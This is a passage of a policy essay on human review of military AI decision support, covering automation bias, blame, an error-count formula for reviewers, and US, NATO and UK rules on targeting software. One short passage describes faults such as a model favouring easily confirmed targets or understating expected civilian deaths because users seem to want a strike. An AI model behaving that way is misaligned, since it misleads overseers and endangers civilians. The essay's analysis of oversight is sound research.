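Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, doubts that soldiers would lose their moral sense so easily. He argues that if people could learn military virtue only in war, civilians would have no basis for judging their armed forces, and most soldiers would see too little fighting to learn it. He discusses Hugh Thompson, the American pilot who landed his helicopter between fleeing villagers and advancing US troops during the My Lai massacre in 1968. Thompson's family valued integrity and denounced racism, and he had been active in the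 Scouts and his church. His courage may have owed as much to that upbringing as to his military experience.

Hovd's reply is persuasive about conscience, but less so about the ability to see that something is wrong. Thompson was at the scene and realised that soldiers were killing unarmed people. An officer looking at labelled boxes on a map may be just as decent and still not notice that a "convoy" is a line of families leaving town. Recognising that takes experience with footage and reports, which an officer can lose without becoming a worse person. Hovd himself thinks the loss is more likely to be in what military institutions can do than in the character of individual soldiers.

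There is little direct evidence that decision support deskills commanders. Vallor calls deskilling an empirical question that depends on how people use a technology, and notes that office computers freed many workers from filing and copying to do more demanding work. Ringquist and Thompson describe Israel's targeting systems but decline to judge whether the leaders involved lost any moral skill. Dorsey cites a medical study in which AI decision support made doctors worse at detecting cancer. The study makes a similar decline among image analysts plausible, but it is weaker evidence about commanders, whose work is more varied and whose mistakes are harder to score.

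### Blame without control

When an automated system fails, the person closest to it often takes the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish of the Data & Society Research Institute uses the title phrase for people blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. She compares them to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that the blame they absorb protects the technological system.

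One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level that mattered, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

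Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse, but they made the wrong decision because their instruments gave them wrong information. Blaming them drew attention away from the designers of the control room and from managers who had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

A military analyst who confirms a false label from the software could be in a similar position. Engineers chose how confident the software must be before it identifies a vehicle as a launcher. Officials accepted the test results, and a commander decided how many targets the shift should process. But the analyst's name is on the approval. A nominal review can therefore harm the reviewer as well as the victims of the strike.

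Kahn replies that armed forces already have rules for assigning responsibility when ships run aground or planes crash, and will write similar ones for AI. Ringquist and Thompson add that the commander remains responsible whatever the software recommends, and that its designers share that responsibility. These replies address the fear that nobody will be held responsible for a mistake, whereas Elish is concerned that the wrong person will be.

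Holding a ship's captain responsible usually seems fair because the captain controls the ship's speed and supervises the crew. Rules for decision support could also tie responsibility to control by covering the people who set the software's thresholds, approved it for use and decided how fast others had to work. Rules that covered only the analyst would formally assign blame to someone with little control over the system.

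### When advice becomes an order

Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke take the worry about deference furthest in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (2023). Military planners often describe future human-machine teams as centaurs, with a human head directing a powerful machine body. Sparrow and Henschke expect many teams to resemble minotaurs, which have a beast's head on a human body, with machines doing more of the thinking and people doing the physical work. Software is already good at ranking targets and planning routes, but robots still struggle to load ammunition or cross mud.

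They expect military stores and logistics to follow civilian companies in this. At Amazon's warehouses, software directs workers to the items they must collect, and they could not find the goods without it. Long-haul drivers increasingly follow routes set by software that also monitors their speed. An army driver whose convoy leaves at a time set by the planning system would be in much the same position, even if an officer formally approved the schedule.

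Sparrow and Henschke forecast that software's advice could eventually have the force of orders in combat, without anyone giving the software authority. Soldiers would start by trusting advice that was usually right. The software would also draw on more sensor data than any soldier could see, so a soldier who ignored it might endanger the whole squad. Sparrow and Henschke see strong reasons to welcome teams directed by software, which might win battles and reduce deaths from friendly fire. They are uneasy about machines sending people to their deaths, but acknowledge that human commanders also use soldiers as means to an end.

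If the software were more accurate than any human, the argument from nominal review would be much weaker, because officers who overruled the software would usually make things worse. Review might still have some value, since a less accurate person can catch some of the software's mistakes. Suppose the software is wrong about 10 targets in 1,000, and a careful reviewer catches 4 of them but also holds up 20 valid strikes. If those strikes can wait, the review is worthwhile. It would be worthless only if the reviewer caught nothing, or if the delays led to more deaths than the review prevented.

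The responsibility argument would still hold. Accidents would be rarer, but blaming the reviewer for one would be even less fair, because the system's good record would have given them little reason to doubt it. Better rules could solve that problem without changing the software.

The objection about deskilling would also hold, at least in principle, if machines made better decisions than soldiers. Vallor assumes this for the sake of argument and still thinks the loss of moral skill would matter, much as people regret the loss of a craft when factories make equally good products. She accepts that any moral assessment would have to take a reduction in civilian deaths into account. It is hard to see why a family should face a greater risk of being bombed so that officers can keep in practice. The practical case for keeping those skills is stronger, because the enemy may jam the system or the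 war may change in ways the system's designers did not expect.

The framing argument would best survive improvements in accuracy, because accuracy only measures how well a system answers a particular question. A system could identify every vehicle correctly and predict every flight time to the minute without ever suggesting that the commander wait. Greater accuracy also could not settle how many civilian deaths a bridge is worth. A commander who accepts the software's ranking on that point is deferring to the people who chose its scoring rule.

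## The case for managed reliance: judging person and machine as one system

An officer who ignores good advice from software can do as much harm as one who follows bad advice. For example, a program might correctly warn that the enemy has mined a road, but a transport officer might send the trucks anyway because earlier warnings were false. Supporters of managed reliance want armed forces to prevent that mistake as well as automation bias. They judge a system by the decisions people make with it, which depend only partly on the software's accuracy.

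In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) compare two dangers. Research on automation bias suggests that people are often overconfident in AI, while research on algorithm aversion shows that they grow more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise. If both happen in the same headquarters, telling everyone to trust the software less will help the officers who trust it too much but hurt the decisions of those who already trust it too little.

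Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare two similar American air-defence systems. The Army trained its Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, and in 2003 they fired on friendly aircraft. The Navy left more of the decision to its Aegis crews, and in 1988 one crew shot down an Iranian airliner, although the system had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft. Under extreme stress, that crew may have misread the display rather than distrusted it. Still, neither policy was safe by itself. Kahn wants adoption to be "neither too slow nor too careless", and thinks armed forces are well placed to manage this because they control how their people test, train with and use a system.

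### What a commander should ask

In *AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025), its guidance for commanders, CSET groups its questions under scope, data and human-machine interaction.

Scope means the tasks and conditions for which the software is suitable. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), an earlier text of the same guidance, gives the example of a model trained to find flooded buildings in images of Houston. The model would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. The paper also separates forecasts based on physics, such as where a missile will land, from forecasts of what an enemy will do. More data can improve forecasts of enemy behavior, but some uncertainty will always remain.

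The questions about data concern whether it supports the software's conclusions. A single busy sensor can send so many reports from one area that both the software and its users give that area too much weight. Some events, such as uprisings, are also too rare to learn from easily. Forecasters have at most hundreds of uprisings to study, compared with vast records of the weather.

Human-machine interaction includes how people interpret a system's output. Probasco and colleagues compare two ways to present a forecast. Software could tell an officer that there is a 90 per cent chance of an uprising, or that unrest followed in 90 per cent of past cases with the same three warning signs. The second version lets the officer ask how many cases there were and whether the current situation resembles them.

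CSET tells commanders to consider the capabilities and limits of the "human-machine team as a single system", which a test of the software alone cannot reveal. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to qualify AI agents for use in companies, treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or state as an assumption. Adding a reviewer does not guarantee better decisions. The paper cites a review of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

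### Counting the errors that remain

A simple formula gives the number of errors left after review. Software makes N recommendations, each of which is right with probability p. A reviewer catches a share c of the wrong ones, and wrongly overturns a share a of the right ones. The number of errors left is:

N × [(1 − p)(1 − c) + pa]

The first term counts the wrong recommendations that the reviewer accepts, and the second counts the right ones that the reviewer rejects.

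Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations and 95 per cent are right, leaving 50 wrong. A reviewer who overturns 2 per cent of the 950 right ones adds 19 errors. If the reviewer also catches 60 per cent of the wrong ones, 20 get through and the total is 39 errors, compared with 50 without review. If the reviewer catches only 30 per cent, 35 get through and the total is 54, which is worse than no review because the reviewer corrects 15 errors but adds 19.

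Review reduces the total only if c is greater than pa/(1 − p), which is 0.38 in this example. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) set a stricter standard called synergy, which requires the combination to be more accurate than both the machine alone and the person alone. If analysts would have made 30 errors without the software, a team that makes 39 with it is less accurate, though it may be faster.

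Better software makes review harder to justify. If software were 99 per cent accurate, a reviewer who overturned 2 per cent of its correct recommendations would add about twice as many errors as there were to catch. The carrier launch that Kahn describes is a case of this kind. A large advantage for the algorithm may also discourage people from correcting it. Campagner and colleagues identified this risk, which they call a "dominance trap", in their analysis of seven clinical case studies.

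The formula covers only the recommendations that software makes, so omission errors need a separate test. Analysts could, for example, search a random sample of the footage that triggered no alert.

### The same mistake can do different harm

The formula also counts every error equally, which makes little sense for software as varied as the military's. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue against debating military AI as if it were one thing. They find different problems in intelligence tools, target recommendation, maintenance, refuelling and office software.

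A face-recognition system may be biased by people's appearance, while a program that monitors radio traffic may flag a harmless local expression as suspicious. Maintenance software can suffer from survivor bias because an aircraft's data may be lost with the aircraft, so the software may learn least about the most catastrophic failures. A language model that summarises regulations may replace a legal term with an ordinary synonym that has a different meaning in law.

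Wood and colleagues add that an intelligence tool and a target-recommendation tool can make the same mistake and be equally inaccurate. The consequences differ because people use the outputs differently. A mislabelled truck in a weekly traffic summary may waste an analyst's afternoon, but the same label on a target list may get the driver killed.

Analysts can allow for this by weighting each error by the harm it does. Suppose that wrongly striking a building counts as 100 units of harm, and delaying a valid strike that can wait counts as 1. For engine alerts, replacing a sound part counts as 1, and rejecting a correct warning counts as 10 because the engine may fail in flight. These weights are illustrative, and the other numbers are unchanged.

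| Review | Errors left | Harm from strikes | Harm from engine alerts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 50 | 5,000 | 50 |
| Catches 60% of errors | 39 | 2,019 | 210 |
| Catches 30% of errors | 54 | 3,519 | 225 |

For strikes, even the weaker reviewer prevents a great deal of harm, despite leaving more errors. The share of errors that a reviewer must catch to be useful falls from 38 per cent to less than 1 per cent. For engine alerts, both reviewers make things worse because they sometimes reject correct alerts. A squadron could do better by having a mechanic open the engine. If the inspection caught 60 per cent of the false alerts and rejected only one correct alert in 1,000, the harm would fall to about 30.

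Choosing the weights is a moral judgement, and Dorsey's point that lives and military advantage have no common unit applies here too, but exact weights are often unnecessary. In *Counting the Bandages*, an essay on measuring the time that AI saves, Lijo (2026) calculates how bad an error must be before a tool stops being worth using. The same method works for review. The weaker reviewer catches 15 errors and adds 19, so the review is worthwhile if a wrong strike is more than about 1.3 times as bad as wrongly stopping a valid one. Most people would accept that ratio for a strike on a building that can be delayed. The ratio is less obviously acceptable when the target is a launcher about to fire on a barracks, since stopping a valid strike may then lead to deaths too.

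### Time for each recommendation

Reviewers catch fewer errors when they have less time. The average time available for each recommendation is the reviewers' total working hours divided by the number of recommendations. Probasco reports an Army goal of 1,000 decisions an hour. If all 20 people in the cell do nothing but review, they have an average of 72 seconds for each decision. If only five of them are reviewing, they have 18 seconds.

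Lijo uses a formula from search theory to estimate how likely a reviewer is to find an error in a given time. If finding an error takes κ minutes on average, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). With an illustrative average of five minutes, a reviewer with 72 seconds would catch about 21 per cent of errors, and one with 18 seconds about 6 per cent. Both are well below the 38 per cent needed in the unweighted example.

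Catching 38 per cent would take about 2.4 minutes per recommendation, so the Army would need 40 full-time reviewers to keep up with 1,000 an hour. Catching 60 per cent would take about 4.6 minutes and 76 reviewers. Actual times would depend on the task, and some errors are obvious at a glance. But if commanders raise the pace without adding reviewers or making errors easier to find, c will fall. Probasco and colleagues advise organisations to match the speed and number of decisions to the quality of their processes and tools.

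Software can make checking both faster and more accurate. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewing court cases with an AI assistant spent over 25 per cent less time on each requirement, and their accuracy rose by 6 per cent. The assistant supplied citations, which can direct a reviewer to the relevant evidence, but an analyst with only one blurred image would have nothing comparable to look up.

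People who believe that software rarely errs will spend less time checking it. In Lijo's model, too much trust wastes more time than too little. When errors are common enough to be worth checking for, a worker might believe the software errs a tenth as often as it does. With the five-minute average, this worker saves about 12 minutes per task but causes a net loss of 33.5 minutes once others have dealt with the extra errors. A worker who overestimates the error rate by the same factor loses only 7 minutes.

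Lijo tested part of this with an AI reviewer that checked figures in business briefs. When Lijo told it that the drafts contained a tenth as many errors as they did, it let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The experiment shows how false information about accuracy can reduce checking, but it gives no direct evidence about people.

A commander who wants to drop review altogether needs a lot of evidence that the software is accurate enough. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, testers would have to check about 3,000 recommendations and find no errors. They would also have to test the software on the task it will be used for, under similar conditions, for the reasons CSET gives. The software's confidence score is a poor substitute for this testing, since Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn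 that image classifiers can report wrong labels with high confidence.

### When the reviewer repeats the machine's mistake

Extra time helps little if the reviewer relies on the same faulty data as the software. If both use an old map that marks a clinic as a barracks, the analyst may spend an hour on the case and still agree with the software. If 70 per cent of the software's errors come from data like this that the reviewer cannot question, c cannot rise above 0.3, however many reviewers there are.

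The reviewer may even become more confident. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats the AI's assessment as independent of their own, although both rely on some of the same information. The person counts that shared evidence twice and mistakes agreement for confirmation. A report from a patrol that has seen the building would help the reviewer more than another look at the map.

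People and machines can also make similar mistakes for other reasons. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that human and language-model errors tended to occur together, especially on a set of forecasting questions. The researchers tried to change this by prompting the models to reason differently or to correct for human errors, but only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and task reversed the pattern.

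Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, provide figures close to c and a. They collected answers from 416 people to 3,957 questions, some of which asked whether an AI agent's plan was safe. An AI model alone got 65.3 per cent right, and groups of three people working without it got 62.5 per cent. On the questions the model got wrong, the unassisted groups were right 36.7 per cent of the time, but groups that saw a list of answers suggested by the model were right only 20.6 per cent. The assisted groups did better than the unassisted groups on the questions the model got right, but their overall accuracy was slightly lower, at 61.7 per cent.

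That is 347 errors per 1,000 questions for the model, 375 for unassisted people and 383 for people with the list. Always replacing the model's answer with the human one would have added errors, with or without the list. The participants were civilians recruited online, unlike the cadets in the West Point experiment. The comparison also does not prove that the suggestions caused the drop in corrections.

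Shi and colleagues also found that people and the model often got different questions wrong. Someone who always picked the better of the two answers would have got 78 per cent right. Campagner and colleagues likewise conclude that a team can beat both its members despite some automation bias, provided their errors differ enough. This is a reason for an armed force to give reviewers a source that the software did not use, before asking them to look harder at its output.

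### Who answers for a death

Critics object that this approach reduces judgement to catching errors. Bode argues that human-machine interaction is more than a set of "straightforward problems to solve", because sharing decisions between people and machines raises ethical and legal questions about agency. Wood and colleagues are especially concerned about target recommendations, which may let people offload the decision about who lives or dies. The formula does not account for this. Even if a unit cut its errors from 39 to 3, the family of someone it killed could still ask who decided on the strike and why.

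The calculation also requires a right answer. Investigators may be able to establish whether a vehicle was a missile launcher, but they can't similarly score a commander's view that 12 civilian deaths would be excessive. To measure c for that decision, a force would first have to choose whose moral judgement counted as correct.

Supporters of managed reliance can reply that their proposal does not replace responsibility with a score. Kahn holds that people remain responsible even when they do not directly control each step, and CSET says that human judgement is still necessary where uncertainty cannot be removed. Measuring review can also help prevent the unfair blame Elish describes by showing when an analyst had little chance of catching a false label.

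This reply works well for factual errors, but a commander still has to make proportionality decisions and give reasons for them, however well the team performs on other tasks.

The choice is harder when requiring human approval makes the results worse. If the situation is urgent and a wrong strike would do about as much harm as a wrongly stopped one, the weaker reviewer leaves 54 errors instead of 50. Someone who believes that only a person may decide to kill might accept the four extra errors, while someone who gives priority to the people harmed by them would not. The calculation cannot settle that disagreement, which arises only because the review is poor. With enough time and independent evidence to catch more than 38 per cent of the errors, the same reviewer would reduce the total.

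## What the directives require and whether they cover decision support

Since 2012, Pentagon policy has required that people be able to exercise judgement when autonomous weapons use force. Officials wrote that policy with missiles and drones in mind. People now disagree about whether it also covers software that proposes targets to a person. The answer determines how much of the checking described so far is a legal or official duty rather than only good practice.

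### Directive 3000.09

The policy's latest public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon can engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

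The directive also covers guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It excludes cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms and any system that is not a weapon system. It applies only to the Pentagon. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that it does not cover the CIA, which has been actively involved in using armed drones.

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend a base against a missile salvo. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily, and relevant staff must be able to audit the data sources. These requirements mostly concern equipment and preparation. They make judgement possible but don't show whether an operator exercised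 it on a particular day.

The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats said in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague, because the right level of judgement depends on where the weapon operates. It also depends on the weapon's function, the time available and the ways it might fail. A ship's crew facing incoming missiles might appropriately switch on a defensive system and watch it work, but an officer choosing a building to strike in a city would need to do much more.

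That flexibility is sensible, but it leaves inspectors with little to measure. The directive sets no minimum time for a decision and doesn't list what the person must have seen, so a nominal review could satisfy it. Officials also describe the rule as stricter than it is. A Pentagon official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the 2012 version, notes that the policy never uses that phrase and doesn't ban autonomous weapons. The 2023 revision kept the standard of "appropriate" judgement.

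On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, and that week the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate* was still discussing what the update should contain. Public reporting up to early December shows no new version, though the Pentagon could have issued one without announcing it.

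The order calls for adopting AI in a way that respects the chain of command, but it also directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. Worried about that combination, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

### The gap and the case that there isn't one

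In their IAPS memo, Brianna Rosen and Bill Anderson-Samways argue that the directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence, generates targets or ranks courses of action. They write that policymakers have paid little attention to such systems because of a "flawed presumption" that software preserves human judgement if it influences a use of force without carrying it out.

Whether an image-recognition model is subject to senior review depends on where it is used. If engineers put it in a drone that finds and attacks launchers without human intervention, the drone would normally need the senior officials' approval twice. Suppose the same model is used in a headquarters, where an analyst accepts its label and a guided missile then flies to the target. An operator has selected that target, so the missile counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. This classification does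 not depend on how long the analyst studied the footage before accepting the label.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive. Commanders would have to name one accountable person for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. Operators would have to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of targeting, and the system would keep human-readable logs. Lawyers would review decision-support software as a "means or method of warfare", as they already review new weapons.

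They also call for tests for faults that a reviewer might not notice. For example, a model might learn to favour minor targets because analysts can confirm them easily, or a language model might understate expected civilian deaths because its users seem to want the strike to go ahead. Researchers have observed such faults in experiments with commercial models. This makes the faults plausible in a military system but does not show how common they would be there.

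Naming an accountable person would help investigators, but that person could become one of Elish's crumple zones if they lack enough time and information. The proposal for careful review at each stage is more useful, although "carefully" is as hard to measure as "appropriate".

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and recommends treating the software kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. The design and testing rules could then apply to software used in headquarters, but it would be hard to decide which software counts as part of the weapon. A program that ranks targets clearly would, but a fuel forecast that helps determine which aircraft can reach those targets might or might not. Just Security also finds it unclear how the current definitions would classify AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders.

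The Pentagon's position is that existing rules already bind the commander. The official who spoke to NOTUS said that responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". Under US targeting doctrine, staff vet the intelligence behind a target and check the target against the law before a strike. Rules of engagement set out when and against whom forces may act. These duties apply whether the suggestion came from a program or a person. Directive 3000.09 also requires people who authorise or operate weapons to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

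On this reading, a separate rule for software would add paperwork and might encourage officers to think an approved system had taken over some of their responsibility. Michael Horowitz, who was in charge of updating the directive in 2022, told NOTUS he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. He still thinks Congress could usefully write the human's central role into law.

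The Pentagon imposes duties on both the people who use weapon systems and the people who build them. Directive 3000.09 imposes neither kind of duty for decision support, and the other law and doctrine that apply mainly address the user. The Pentagon is right that no commander can lawfully bomb a clinic because a program recommended it, but the commander's duty doesn't ensure that the program shows the date of a satellite image.

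Doctrine can also change faster than law. *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik and based on Western press reports, describes a revised US targeting doctrine under which humans still initiate actions. The doctrine reportedly also describes a possible shift to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. If this second-hand account is accurate, the doctrine is a less secure substitute for a rule on software than the official implied.

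### Everything feasible

The most demanding rule on checking targets is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which was added to the Geneva Conventions in 1977, long before any of this software existed. It requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military one, to choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm, and to obey the rule of proportionality. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian.

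Britain and most other NATO members are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Since 2023 the Pentagon has also instructed commanders, in its law of war manual, to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

States generally understand "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. In 2000, a committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal called the obligation to do what is feasible "high but not absolute". It wrote that commanders must set up an effective intelligence-gathering system and direct their forces to use available technical means to identify targets. A good image-recognition model could be one of those means, so the obligation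 may sometimes be a reason to use AI.

A label from the model is only evidence, however, and may be weaker than it looks. Suppose a model scans 1,000 buildings, of which 50 are command posts. It detects 90 per cent of the command posts and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other buildings, so it flags 45 command posts and about 48 other buildings. The model has classified almost 95 per cent of the buildings correctly, but about half of its flags are wrong. An officer who knows only the 95 per cent figure could badly misjudge the chance that a flagged building is a lawful target.

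That officer therefore needs to know how often flags are right in this area, and should look for evidence the model did not use. If the strike can wait until evening and a drone is twenty minutes away, it is feasible to take another look and to check the date of the image. The date matters because a building's use can change, as reportedly happened with the girls' school in Minab that US forces struck early in the Iran war. If the building seems to hold a launcher about to fire on a barracks, fewer checks are feasible. Someone still has to keep watching, because the duty to cancel the strike continues after approval.

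Article 57 is also relevant to the options that software leaves out. When several military targets would offer a similar advantage, attackers must choose the one expected to endanger civilians least. In the earlier example, that might have been the road beyond the bridge, which the software never offered. The staff who configured the list may be among "those who plan" the attack, in which case they would share legal responsibility for the omission.

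The same wording supports Human Rights Watch's argument about self-imposed time pressure, since a headquarters that sets a pace of 1,000 decisions an hour has made a planning choice. But the article sets no minimum time or number of sources, and it allows for honest mistakes made on the information reasonably available. Although it gives a conscientious officer grounds to refuse a rushed approval, it is much less help to an investigator trying to prove that 72 seconds was too short.

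### Broader principles with less force

Several other instruments use wording that covers decision support. They include the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles, the British defence ministry's directive on dependable AI (JSP 936), and the principles of responsible use that NATO adopted in 2021. The United States also led a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. States have separately negotiated a text on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers.

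| Instrument | Status | Reaches decision support? | Wording on judgement or reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon AI principles | Department policy | Yes | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" |
| JSP 936 | Internal British policy, issued in 2024 | Yes | Clear human responsibility and defined means of control |
| NATO principles | Political commitment | Yes | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" |
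| Political Declaration | Voluntary, not legally binding | Yes | Training to "mitigate the risk of automation bias" |
| Weapons-convention text | Negotiating draft | No | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" |

The Pentagon's principles require judgement and care with AI in general, while the directive requires them in the use of force. The principles also require relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and the department to test each system within explicit, well-defined uses. Taken strictly, that would mean testing a vehicle-recognition model on the kind of terrain where analysts will use it. But the principles give no board the power to hold back a decision-support system that fails, a power the directive provides for autonomous weapons.

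It is uncertain how much the directives will matter in future, because the June memorandum directs the Pentagon to align all relevant policies with the memorandum's aims. The memorandum requires AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It also orders a curriculum on what current AI can and cannot do. The memorandum does not mention automation bias or over-reliance.

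The same memorandum rescinded a 2024 order by President Biden and its associated guidance. The framework issued with that order required agencies to ensure appropriate human oversight of decisions and recommendations from high-impact AI. Trump ordered a replacement governance policy within 90 days. Whether that policy restores the oversight requirement matters more for decision support than a new definition of an autonomous weapon would.

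JSP 936 turns Britain's ethical principles into tasks for particular officials. Defence organisations appoint senior officers for responsible AI, and project teams assess ethical risks over a system's life. The principles call for "clearly defined means by which human control is exercised". This requirement is closer to managed reliance than a general appeal to judgement is, because a team has to explain how the control will work. But it does not specify how many errors a reviewer should be able to catch.

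NATO's principles cover the alliance's own version of the Maven Smart System, but member states apply them through national policy. The Political Declaration, which more than 50 states have endorsed, is the only adopted instrument in the table that names automation bias in its core commitments. It addresses the bias through training, so that people who use or approve AI understand its limits well enough to judge it in context. An analyst who has learned to distrust an old image still needs a new one, which training can't supply. No inspector checks whether states keep the commitment.

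The weapons-convention talks could produce binding law, but on a narrower subject. The draft describes a system that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention, which excludes software that gives a person a ranked list. A protocol with that scope would not close the gap that Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe. The expert group's mandate required it to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The convention works by consensus, so one state can block an agreement, and Just Security attributes much of the slow progress to disputes over definitions.

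### A minimum set by Congress

Members of Congress have tried to write a human role into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a framework on 10 June as part of the annual defence bill. Most of the framework came from a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

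The framework repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene or stop it, and take manual control. The system must keep records of the data and logic behind its selection of targets. The committee also wants a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and it would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

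One clause of the Senate text would apply directly to decision support. NOTUS reports that it would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without the "incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". This would close part of the gap, because planning happens before any weapon moves, but it would also write "appropriate", which the directive leaves undefined, into law. The records and the repository might help more in practice. If they included recommendations that reviewers stopped, the Pentagon could begin to estimate what share of wrong recommendations its reviewers catch. Managed reliance depends on that figure, and nobody has published it for Maven.

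The committee assigns the Pentagon's operational testing office to check performance in realistic conditions, but the department has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

In April 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) made a more specific proposal, asking Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to urgent defensive systems. A numerical minimum is easier to enforce than a qualitative standard. Five seconds might let a supervisor stop an obviously mistaken shot, but it is far too short to check a target recommendation. A reviewer would catch fewer than 2 per cent of errors in that time, based on the search formula and five-minute average used earlier.

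ARI's window would not normally apply to Maven, which the group describes as a "non-lethal application with lethal implications" because humans decide what to do with the targets. ARI's other main proposal, which fits decision support better, would require suppliers to document a system's training data, known failure modes and appropriate uses before winning a contract. A commander could then see, for example, that a model had never been tested on desert towns.

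Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, warned in the NOTUS report that a policy on this technology may be outdated within six months. That is a good reason not to name particular models or techniques in a statute. It is a weaker objection to requiring records or enough time to examine evidence, because those needs don't change with each new model.

According to the Arms Control Association, the House committee's less detailed version requires the Pentagon to update its own directive while considering many of the same issues, and leaves the department more discretion. The annual bill was still before Congress on 8 December 2026, the date on the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

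### Limits in a supplier's contract

A company can also set limits through its terms of use. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 was partly over whether the military could use Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth had ordered suppliers in January to accept any lawful use of their models, but Anthropic wanted to keep its restrictions. Anthropic sued the administration in March.

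That restriction had much the same scope as Directive 3000.09. It concerned weapons that act without a person, whereas Claude was reportedly helping staff identify targets through Maven. A supplier could set stricter terms, such as requiring a second source for each target. But outsiders could seldom check compliance, and the customer could move to another supplier.

One can also reasonably object to letting a private firm decide how an elected government's forces may fight, especially if the firm could switch off a tool in the middle of an operation. Trump's June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can block or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. It also directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though it allows temporary waivers. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit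 how the government uses their products. If agencies apply it that way, limits on military use will have to come from the government.

### Little about logistics

Almost none of these rules were written for logistics. Directive 3000.09 excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, so it covers neither a driverless fuel truck nor a program that packs spare parts. Article 57's duty of "constant care" extends to military operations in general, and may well apply when software routes a convoy through a village. That duty protects the villagers but does not entitle the convoy's drivers to a safer route.

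The Pentagon, British and NATO principles and the Political Declaration are broad enough to cover logistics software. They call for testing, understanding and human responsibility, but they don't distinguish an engine alert that a mechanic can check from a stock forecast that nobody can check before the trucks leave. The main provisions of the Senate framework deal with force, nuclear weapons and surveillance. If software wrongly shows that a tank company has three days of fuel, the planner has a general duty of care under these documents but no guidance on when to phone the company to check.

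## How large the gains are in maintenance, supply and planning

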